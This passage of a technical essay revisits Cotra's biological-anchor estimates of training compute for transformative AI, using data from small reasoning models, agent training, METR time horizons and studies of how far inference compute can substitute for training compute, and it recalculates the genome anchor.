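Four projects whose training runs can be compared all started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. That model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024. BroRL continued training the second version of ProRL, so its totals include the earlier stages. DeepScaleR's rollout count comes from its model card, and the other counts are calculated from the steps and batch sizes that He and colleagues list.

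| Training run | Rollouts | Maximum tokens | Formula's samples per actual rollout | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 2.5 million | 36 billion | 15,000 | 40.2% |
| JustRL | 9 million | 140 billion | 4,200 | 52.6% |
| ProRL, version 2 | 28 million | 280 billion | 1,300 | 51.9% |
| BroRL | 53 million | 680 billion | 700 | 57.5% |

The ProRL and BroRL counts include rollouts that the projects discarded because the model always or never solved the problem. About half of the rollouts were discarded, according to an estimate by He and colleagues. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes ProRL's batches as a quarter of the size, which would mean fewer rollouts and an even larger gap from the formula.

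The token figures assume that every answer reached the length limit. JustRL's answers averaged 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for most of its training, so its actual total was probably about 40 billion. For DeepScaleR, He and colleagues report only 2.2 billion, but their inputs multiply to ten times that. Using the larger batch sizes from the model card gives the 36 billion in the table.

These runs used 700 to 15,000 times fewer scored attempts than the formula predicts. A K of 1,700 is probably too high, but dividing it by 20 would still leave a gap of at least 35-fold. At the price Luo and colleagues paid per rollout, 3.7 × 10¹⁰ rollouts would have cost about $67 million instead of $4,500.

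More rollouts did not reliably give a better model. With a third as many rollouts, JustRL scored about as well on AIME 2024 as the second version of ProRL. BroRL scored more than five points higher than ProRL by changing how it used rollouts. *BroRL* (2025) reports raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 after ProRL's 3,000 or so steps. This took only 191 more steps but nearly doubled the total number of rollouts.

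Xu and colleagues do not report how many rollouts VibeThinker-3B used. If it used as many as JustRL and each ran to 40,000 tokens, reinforcement learning would have produced 360 billion tokens.

### The average over all of training

The formula overestimates the number of attempts so badly because these models did not learn mathematics from final scores alone. They had already learned from pretraining and from imitating a stronger model. Cotra allowed for mixtures like this. For a model that learns from N samples with a horizon of 1 and M samples with a horizon of 10,000, she gives the average horizon as:

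(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

Pretraining for small models now typically covers several trillion tokens. Taking 5 trillion as a round figure, and adding 9 million attempts of 40,000 tokens each:

(5 × 10¹² × 1 + 9 × 10⁶ × 40,000) / (5 × 10¹² + 9 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.07 tokens

That is 0.2 subjective seconds at reading speed, below Cotra's short range. The long attempts make up 7% of the tokens and, because of attention, add about 14% to the FLOP of running the model. With JustRL's actual answer lengths, they would add less than 1% to the tokens.

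However, the average understates how much data the model needed, because 5 trillion tokens are about 77 times as many samples as the formula predicts for a model of this size. Developers overtrain small models partly because the finished model takes little compute to run. We can instead choose the horizon that makes the formula match the total amount of data. That horizon is about 80 tokens, or 15 subjective seconds, which is well inside Cotra's short range. A horizon of one token gives about 80 times too little data, and a horizon of 40,000 tokens gives nearly 500 times too much.

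Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which had already gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning. The small models learned from its answers at a horizon of one token. Luo and colleagues estimate that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without this help would take 70,000 chip-hours, which is at most 8 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 5 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. Without distillation, learning from long attempts could therefore take about as much compute as pretraining, although the average horizon would still be only two or three tokens.

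The share of training that consists of long attempts is also growing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that its training recipe kept improving models predictably past 100,000 GPU-hours, about six times the compute used for ProRL. In the running example, 125 million attempts of 40,000 tokens each would contain as many tokens as pretraining.

Cotra described three views of the mixture of horizons that training a transformative model might require. In the first, pretraining teaches the model nearly everything, and a little extra training is enough for it to apply this to long tasks. In the second, long-horizon skills need a fixed share of the samples, such as 1% or 10%, and account for most of the training compute. The third is a compromise in which a share q of the samples has the shortest horizon, a share q of the remainder has a horizon ten times longer,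 and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2.

The average is so sensitive because the longest samples contribute so much to it. At q = 0.8, only about one sample in two million lasts 32 years, but those samples account for more than half of the 15-minute average. Results from small reasoning models fit the first view well for contest mathematics, where the longest samples last two hours. But they don't rule out a tiny share of much longer samples for other skills, which could account for most of the compute.

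### Agents that act over many steps

A model can solve contest problems without interacting with the outside world. Research on agents, which use software tools and respond to the results, gives a better idea of what happens when tasks get longer.

In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on two sets of tasks that involve operating apps and calling software functions. Each attempt had a limit on the number of actions and received a score of 0 or 1 at the end. Raising the limit improved the success rate up to a point that depended on the task. Beyond that point it levelled off, while compute kept growing in proportion to the number of actions.

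They therefore based the limit on the model's recent successful attempts, taking the length that 90% of them stayed within and adding a small margin. Whether the limit started at 10 actions or 50, it settled in the range where success had levelled off. The method achieved the best success rates of those they compared and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

Earlier studies described by Zhang and colleagues support the argument that the horizon depends on how developers train. In these studies, allowing agents many actions from the start of training made them repeat themselves and waste actions, and sometimes made training collapse. Gradually raising the limit on actions worked better. One of the studies also found that, for the same compute, letting an agent take more actions helped more than letting it reason longer before each one. Long reasoning is therefore a poor substitute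 for practice on tasks that require many actions.

Small models have so far made modest gains on long tasks. *ProRL Agent* (2026) used reinforcement learning on software tasks that take many steps, with eight attempts per task. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix real problems in existing software, scores rose from 14.8% to 21.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 9.6% to 18.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 15.4% to 23.6% for a 14-billion-parameter model. These scores are far below what models of this size achieve in contest mathematics. The reason could be that models learn less of what agents need during pretraining, or just that developers have put much more work into training small models for contests.

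### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This describes a finished model, whereas Cotra's horizon describes its training. A model trained almost entirely on predicting single tokens could have a METR horizon of 12 hours, and one trained on year-long attempts could have a METR horizon of zero because it fails at every task.

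The two are only loosely connected. If models succeeded at tasks much longer than any attempt they had trained on, that would be good evidence that short-horizon skills carry over to longer tasks. A rising METR horizon is not enough evidence of this, because developers may also be training on longer tasks.

METR (2026) cautions that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can hand all shorter tasks to a model, since some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated, because the remaining failures are probably harder for people to fix. In a later analysis of its statistical methods, METR (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives would lower the recent 50% estimates and that many would raise the 80% estimates. The results mostly stayed within the original margins of error, which are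 very wide.

### Skills that take months

Cotra expects long horizons mainly because she thinks a transformative model would have to learn new jobs about as efficiently as people do. None of the training runs described here tests this kind of learning. A contest problem takes minutes, and the model's parameters don't change while it solves the problem. A model could be excellent at such problems without being able to spend six months learning how a particular laboratory works and getting steadily better at the job.

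The effective horizon may be short if pretraining has already taught the model most of what such learning requires. Books, code and correspondence describe projects that lasted for years, and a model that predicts them well has to represent plans, mistakes and corrections. Hilton and colleagues estimate that even an extremely large network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 practice as a person, but their networks were trained from scratch, and they expect the gap to be smaller for pretrained ones. The small number of rollouts in the mathematics runs fits this expectation.

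But even if pretraining greatly reduced the number of long samples needed, those samples could still use most of the training compute. At reading speed, a subjective year is about 170 million tokens, so just 30,000 year-long attempts would match 5 trillion tokens of pretraining. If skills of this kind needed 9 million attempts, as JustRL did for mathematics, those attempts would take 300 times as many tokens as pretraining, even before counting the compute for attention. The horizon that makes Cotra's formula fit would then rise from 15 seconds to a little over an hour, still far below the year or more that her long-horizon and genome anchors assume.

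Nobody knows whether 9 million is the right order of magnitude. Success is harder to judge in a year-long project than in a contest problem, which would raise the number. But if long projects consist mostly of familiar shorter tasks, a few thousand attempts might be enough.

Developers may also be able to avoid the longest tasks. Cotra notes that much of the work in law, medicine and consulting comes in separate cases lasting hours or days, and that a model could have a large effect by doing these well while people handle the rest. An eight-hour working day is about 150,000 tokens at reading speed, so nine million attempts of that length would add less than 30% to the tokens in pretraining. Ordinary attention takes much more computation per token at this length, so the attempts would need about 1.3 times as much computation as running the 3-billion-parameter model over all its pretraining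 data. Any developer with the resources for pretraining could still manage that.

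## How far can inference compute replace training compute?

Each anchor gives a single figure for training compute, but a developer can also train a model with less compute and use more inference compute on each problem. The exchange rate is how many times more inference compute a model needs to match one trained with ten times the compute. Most measured rates fall between 10 and 30, and they hold for one or two tenfold cuts in training compute. Extra inference compute helps very little on problems that the less trained model can't even partly solve.

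### Early measurements

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, which combines a network that suggests moves with a search that looks ahead. The size of the search can be changed after training, and Jones varied it from 1 position to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to one position. At that rate, increasing the search from 1 position to 512 can replace about a 200-fold increase in training compute.

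Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and in absolute terms it does. Searching 15 times as much adds a tiny amount of compute to one move, while training ten times as much adds a great deal to the whole project. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position.

Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed other techniques in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how far each technique can substitute inference compute for training compute. The table converts these estimates from powers of ten and adds the implied exchange rate.

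| Technique | Largest saving in training | Extra inference needed | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model on less data | 16× | 5× | 4 |
| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× | 10 |
| Leaving unneeded parameters in the model | 10× | 10× | 10 |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10× | 28× | 28 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 100 |

The survey gives no figures for chain of thought, the technique that matters most for small reasoning models. Models at the time either used it or didn't, so the survey couldn't measure the effect of using more or less of it. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that combining techniques could reduce training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, unless answers were easy to check.

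The exchange rate also determines the cheapest way to divide compute between training and inference. Suppose a developer spends T on training and I on all the inference the model will ever do, and the exchange rate is r. Cutting training by a factor of 10ˢ changes the total to:

T × 10⁻ˢ + I × rˢ

If the present split between training and inference minimizes total compute, no small change in s in either direction can lower that total. This requires T = I × log₁₀ r. Training should therefore take 54% of total compute at Jones's rate of 15 and two thirds at a rate of 100. Epoch AI concludes that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference, as long as they can still trade one for the other.

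Pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²² FLOP, as much as solving 190 million contest problems at 40,000 tokens each. At a rate of 15, this is the right amount of training if the model will solve about 160 million problems. A developer who expected it to solve only a million would do better to train it less and let it reason for longer.

### The exchange in language models

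Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether inference compute could replace training compute on mathematics questions. They compared a language model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and so, with the same amount of training data, took about 14 times as much compute to train. The larger model answered each question once, while the smaller one could revise its answers or search through many candidates scored by a second model.

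To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute over training and use. Let M be the ratio of the models' sizes, and R the number of tokens that a model generates over its lifetime divided by the number it was pretrained on. The smaller model can then multiply its inference compute by:

M + 3(M − 1)/R

The 3 is the ratio of training compute, about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, to the 2 FLOP needed to generate text. When M is 14, the smaller model can use 258 times its normal inference compute if R is 0.16, 63 times if R is 0.79, and 16 times if R is 22. The larger model needs 14 times as much compute per token, so these allowances are only 18, 4.5 and 1.1 times what it uses on an answer.

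When R was below 1, the smaller model generally won on easy and medium questions. There, a 14-fold reduction in training compute required at most an 18-fold increase in inference compute. The larger model was often the better choice on the hardest questions or when R was 22. Snell and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the smaller model got a question right, so a question that is hard for one model could be easy for a better one, and their result doesn't set a fixed limit on which problems a small model can solve.

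Neither of their models had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped benchmark results for newer models, including reasoning models, by training compute. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, the top models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The post gives the difference as 1.4 powers of ten, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, very close to Jones's rate. The difference in FLOP is probably smaller, because models trained with less compute usually have fewer parameters. If models trained with ten times the compute have three times the parameters, the models trained with less compute need only about 5 times as much inference compute to match them.

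The models in this comparison came from different developers and dates, so better training methods may account for part of the difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison, since they came out on the same day and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained five times as much from each extra token, so longer reasoning widened the gap. But on tau2-bench, an easier benchmark, the smaller model gained more per token.

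In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a single teacher model answer each question twice, once with reasoning and once without, and trained models of five sizes on each set of answers. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to reason scored 55.4%, slightly more than the 53.6% of a 14-billion-parameter model trained to answer directly. But with equal compute, models that answered directly were at or near the best accuracy in most comparisons. Reasoning models matched them only on open-ended tasks, and only at 7 billion parameters or more.

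The comparison by Boizard and colleagues evidently leaves out pretraining, so it is weaker evidence against small reasoning models than it seems. They report that one 7-billion-parameter model took one-fifth as much training compute as a 3-billion-parameter one, which is possible only if they counted just fine-tuning. Pretraining the 14-billion-parameter model would take nearly five times as much compute as pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model on the same data. If the smaller model's answers were about seven times as long, it did only 1.5 times as much parameter arithmetic per answer, which is a very good exchange once pretraining is included.

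Stopping training early reduces training compute without making the model smaller. In *FLOP-Efficient Training*, Amer, Dialameh and colleagues report that a partly trained model given extra inference compute can match or beat the fully trained one, with substantially less training compute.

### When longer reasoning stops helping

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the long and short answers that eight models gave to the same problems. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long answers and 22% of its short ones. DeepSeek-R1 did better with short answers, getting 61% right compared with 48% of its long ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their reinforcement learning methods. They also tested beam search, which develops several partial answers at once and keeps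 the most probable. Using more compute to keep more partial answers either lowered accuracy or left it unchanged.

A long answer may be wrong because the model was already failing to solve the problem, so these figures don't show that R1 would do better if it stopped sooner. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, but when they cut long answers short, the loss in accuracy cancelled out the reduction in compute.

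Training also affects how much a model gains from extra inference compute. In the simplified mathematical model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), more training makes performance improve faster with repeated attempts, up to a point, so a developer who cuts training also makes each unit of inference compute less useful. In another simplified model, from *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra inference compute is better than extra training if the task is easy enough and the method for scoring candidate answers is good. The advantage of inference compute shrinks as the task gets harder, much as Snell and colleagues found in their experiments.

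### The Train-to-Test scaling laws

If developers know that a model will use a lot of inference compute, they can train it differently. The usual guide to training is DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which implies that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model with about 20 tokens of data per parameter. That rule ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out what changes if the finished model makes repeated attempts at each problem.

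They choose three numbers together: the parameters N, the training tokens D and the attempts k. Training can use at most C_train FLOP and inference at most C_inf, so:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

C_inf is the compute budget for each token of the answer, summed over all attempts, so a smaller model can make more attempts on the same budget. With 2 × 10⁹ FLOP, a model with 37 million parameters can make 27 attempts, while one with 901 million can make one.

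Roberts and colleagues predict performance in two ways. The first adds a term for repeated attempts to Chinchilla's formula for the model's error, or loss:

Loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᵍ

E, A, B, G and the three exponents are constants fitted to data. Each term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, data or attempts, and E is the error that remains however large all three become.

The second approach predicts the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of answering a question correctly on a single attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Using the test's average p in this formula would overestimate the share. For example, a model that always gets half the questions right and never gets the others has an average p of 50%. The formula would predict that it solves 99.9% of the questions in ten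 attempts, but it would still solve only half. Roberts and colleagues therefore let p vary between questions according to a beta distribution, and estimate the distribution's shape from the model's loss.

Both versions were fitted to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on 50 million to 120 billion tokens. The eight tasks included predicting the last word of a passage, answering school science questions and doing simple arithmetic reasoning. At every training budget, the best model under both versions was much smaller, and trained on far more data per parameter, than under Chinchilla's rule.

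The table compares the best heavily trained model with the best Chinchilla-style one, at a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹. Each percentage is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and the number in brackets is the model's parameter count.

| Task | Heavily trained model | Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
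| Arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| Cause and effect | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37M) | 1.1% (901M) |
| Science with background facts (OpenBookQA) | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |

This training budget gives the 37-million-parameter model about 3,100 tokens per parameter. Developers already train small reasoning models at similar ratios. For example, pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens uses about 1,700 tokens per parameter, more than 80 times Chinchilla's ratio.

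Roberts and colleagues also tested their laws outside the range they were fitted to. They refitted the laws to 85 existing models, then predicted the results of 21 new ones trained with far more data per parameter. The relative error was 2.8% for the version based on loss and 8.4% for the other, and both somewhat overestimated performance. Small models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, though the best ratio of data to parameters became less extreme. On SciQ, one form of fine-tuning raised the best heavily trained model to 66.8% and the best Chinchilla-style one to 57.6%.

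The laws apply less directly to a model that writes 40,000 tokens of reasoning. They describe separate attempts, which can't build on one another the way steps in a single chain can. They also count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, and their inference budget includes only parameter arithmetic. Including attention and memory traffic would count most against the smallest models, as Sadhukhan and colleagues found when they put the threshold for efficient reasoning at 14 billion parameters.

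The experiments are also small. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget they tested. Several scores in the table are close to zero, partly because they measure the probability of producing the exact text of the answer instead of choosing it from a list. The experiments are good evidence that developers should train small models heavily if they plan to run them many times, but don't measure how much training compute a single long chain of reasoning can replace.

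### The cost of steady gains

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart in which the model's AIME score rose steadily with inference compute. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that the axis for compute was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means:

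Score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each further gain of b points therefore takes ten times as much compute. If b were 10, raising a score from 40% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.

Ord notes that the compute needed often rises this way under brute force, when a system tries the same approach repeatedly. In another team's experiments, models that made up to thousands of separate attempts at each problem produced similar lines, at least between scores of about 20% and 80%. OpenAI's chart therefore couldn't show whether o1 did better than brute force, though Ord guessed that it did. A steeper line or a higher final score would be better evidence. Shifting the line sideways only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor.

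Ord's example of the cost was o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. In its most expensive setting, o3 took about $3,000 to solve a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Ord assumed that costs would fall about fourfold a year, which would close this gap in five years. They have fallen much faster. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index fell by a median of 73-fold a year, which would close a thousandfold gap in about 19 months. The estimates vary a lot between score levels, but exponentially rising costs are less of an obstacle when prices fall that quickly.

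McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what larger inference budgets achieve. Working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, they tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model had 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt and could submit up to 999 answers. When the text grew too long, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. In half of the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

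The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase, which puts the results on Ord's scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
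| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the usual budget was already close to the limit. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

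These results support Ord's view of how much inference compute large gains require, since the two large gains, of about 12 points each, took 10 and 78 times as many tokens. But they also show the progress Ord wanted to see, with newer models solving harder problems more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off at smaller token budgets than most of the later ones. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. How much a model gains from inference compute therefore depends on how it was trained, so the exchange rate between training and inference compute can change from one generation of models to the next.

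The models rarely ran out of tokens. On four of the five benchmarks, more than 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. A larger budget would have made little difference to those runs unless the model also found new approaches.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. The Train-to-Test laws could therefore be a poor guide to models that are good at long reasoning.

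Like Roberts and colleagues, they counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The budgets also include text that the model rereads, so a budget of 10 million tokens is not equivalent to 250 chains of 40,000 reasoning tokens.

### From one training figure to a curve

If inference compute can replace some training compute, an anchor's estimate is one point on a curve of training and inference pairs that give the same performance. Cotra's short-horizon neural network anchor has a median of 10³¹ FLOP for training and a running cost of about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Her estimate allows at most ten forward passes a second, which leaves little room for reasoning before each answer, so we can treat it as the low-inference end of the curve. At an exchange rate of 15, a model trained with T FLOP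 then needs:

F = 10¹⁶ × 15^(log₁₀(10³¹/T))

Cutting training compute to a tenth, 10³⁰ FLOP, raises inference compute to 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per subjective second. A problem that takes 12 subjective minutes would then require 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10¹⁸.

Which option uses less compute in total depends on how much people use the model. Training less saves 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP but adds 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for every subjective second of use. The extra inference cancels the saving after about 6.4 × 10¹³ subjective seconds, or two million years of running time across all copies, which a million copies would reach in two years. A developer who wants to show that transformative AI is possible should therefore train less, while one who plans to deploy it throughout the economy should train more.

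Using the higher inference compute as F in Cotra's training formula, with P and H unchanged, would multiply the training estimate by 15 and more than cancel the saving. Inference compute can therefore replace training compute only if the model learns mostly from short samples and reasons at length mainly after training. Small reasoning models meet this condition because they learn mostly by predicting single tokens.

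A second tenfold cut in training compute would bring it down to 10²⁹ FLOP and raise the compute needed to run the model to about 2 × 10¹⁸, if the trade-off rate stayed the same. That is near the limit of what the measurements support. They come from board games and from language models trained with at most a millionth of the compute the anchor assumes. Even if both cuts were possible, they would change the estimate less than the choice of horizon, since Cotra's short- and medium-horizon medians differ by a factor of 3,000.

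How far inference compute can replace training compute also depends on the task. It can go furthest when a program can check answers with little compute, because the model can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. When a task needs knowledge that is in neither the model's parameters nor its input, the developer has to use training compute instead.

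## What training compute does a genome-sized model now imply?

Cotra's genome anchor has a median of about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Replacing its brain-scale running compute with that of the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its horizon of years with a 12-minute contest problem, lowers the estimate to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining a real model of this size took almost exactly that much compute, but the agreement is a coincidence. The lower estimate is for learning to solve contest problems, which is very different from transformative work.

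### Changing one input at a time

Dividing the published median by 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and by a mid-range horizon of 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds gives about 1.8 billion samples. The table keeps that number fixed and changes the other two inputs in turn.

| Inputs | FLOP per subjective second | Horizon (subjective seconds) | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's original values | 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10³³ |
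| Running compute of the small model | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, with a 12-minute horizon | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 720 | 4 × 10²³ |

The middle row divides the estimate by 30,000. Its running compute is the arithmetic the model does with its parameters to write 40,000 tokens, divided by the 12 minutes a person gets. Using this figure means assuming that a transformative model could run on as little computation as a model that solves contest problems.

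It also means ignoring attention, which is a much bigger assumption over years than over minutes. A model that kept the same pace for 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds would write 9.4 billion tokens. If it compared each new token with every earlier one, a single attempt would take 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training would take 2 × 10³⁴, nearly eight times Cotra's original estimate. Its KV cache would grow to about 350 terabytes. The 10²⁹ figure therefore holds only for a model that keeps a limited record of its past, for example by replacing old text with summaries.

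Cutting the horizon to 12 minutes divides the estimate by another 240,000, so it matters more than the change in running compute. This cut assumes that a model can learn everything it needs from tasks that take a person 12 minutes. Cotra chose a horizon of years for this anchor because she expected that such short tasks would not be enough.

The table also mismatches its inputs, using the number of samples for a model with 750 million parameters but the running compute for one with 3 billion. At Cotra's exponent of 0.8, four times the parameters need about three times the samples, which raises the last figure to 1.3 × 10²⁴. If we instead use 750 million parameters for both and keep the amount of writing the same, the figure falls to 1 × 10²³.

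The exponent is out of date. Jacob Hilton, who led the MNIST experiment on horizons, pointed this out in a comment on nostalgebraist's link post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The Chinchilla study had found that the best amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones, this raises the training estimate tenfold. It makes little difference to the genome anchor, because 750 million parameters was already an ordinary model size in 2020. The calculation above would need four times as many samples instead of three times as many.

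### The pretraining compute of a real small model

VibeThinker-3B started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which went through two long rounds of pretraining. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens for the general models, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation. Hui and colleagues then trained the coding models on another 5.5 trillion, of which about 0.3 trillion were long stretches of code from whole software projects. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 to run the model and 4 to work out how to adjust it. If the 3-billion-parameter model saw all the data:

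6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (23.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is nearly five times the round figure of 5 trillion tokens used earlier for a typical small model. With the larger number, the horizon that makes Cotra's formula fit rises from 15 subjective seconds to about a minute.

Reinforcement learning probably added little to training compute. Generating nine million attempts of 40,000 tokens each and training on them would take about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 2% of pretraining compute, or about 4% if attention is included.

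The recalculated anchor and the real pretraining run both come to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The anchor's 1.8 billion attempts would contain 71 trillion tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, whereas pretraining used a third as many tokens at 6 FLOP per parameter. Cotra's formula multiplies running compute by experience and leaves out the compute needed to adjust the parameters. Adding that compute would make the anchor's estimate four times as high, and it would no longer match the pretraining run.

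The samples also differ in how often they provide feedback, which comes on every token in pretraining but only once per 40,000 tokens in the recalculated anchor. Generating nine million scored attempts takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half a per cent of the anchor's figure. Nearly all the compute actually used in training went into predicting single tokens, which the recalculated anchor doesn't include.

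Developers overtrain small models, so the pretraining figure overstates the compute that a model of this size requires. Under Chinchilla's rule, the same network would have needed about 10²¹ FLOP, 400 times less.

Developers have already used 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train a small model, and the result was not transformative. This is the plainest objection to treating that figure as a requirement for transformative AI. Cotra used a similar argument in 2020 to rule out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduce the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with larger reductions at the low end. A requirement of 4 × 10²³ would have kept only about a sixth of its original probability.

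With the small model's inputs, the genome anchor is nearly the same calculation as one Cotra had already done for a much more modest model. That calculation, her mouse comparison about learning new video games, comes to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

### How the estimate moves

The next table varies the reasoning length, the number of attempts and the horizon, and keeps the number of samples at 1.8 billion. In the rows with longer horizons, the model still writes 40,000 tokens for every 12 minutes.

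| Each training sample | Training FLOP, parameter arithmetic only | Training FLOP with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes, 15,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| 12 minutes, 40,000 tokens | 4.2 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| 12 minutes, 80,000 tokens | 8.5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 12 minutes, 32 attempts of 40,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 hours | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10³² |
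| 5.4 years | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 × 10³⁴ |

Longer reasoning within the 12 minutes changes the training compute estimate by a factor of a few at most. Extra attempts change it more, but only if developers use them during training, for example by scoring the most common answer among 32 attempts. A developer who trains on single attempts and adds majority voting afterwards, as Xu and colleagues did, uses no extra training compute.

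The horizon matters far more than either. Going from 12 minutes to a working day multiplies the estimate by 40 without attention and by about 800 with it. At a one-year horizon, the two columns differ by a factor of more than 40,000, so the compute needed to train over long episodes depends heavily on how the model stores what has already happened. Work on small reasoning models has not resolved that question, because contest problems fit within an ordinary context window.

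The table's fixed number of samples is a weakness. If K is 1,700, as in Cotra's worked example, every figure is about 12 times higher. The mathematics runs suggest much lower figures, because the models had already learned most of what they needed in pretraining. We don't know whether that would hold for tasks lasting a year.

### What the teacher adds

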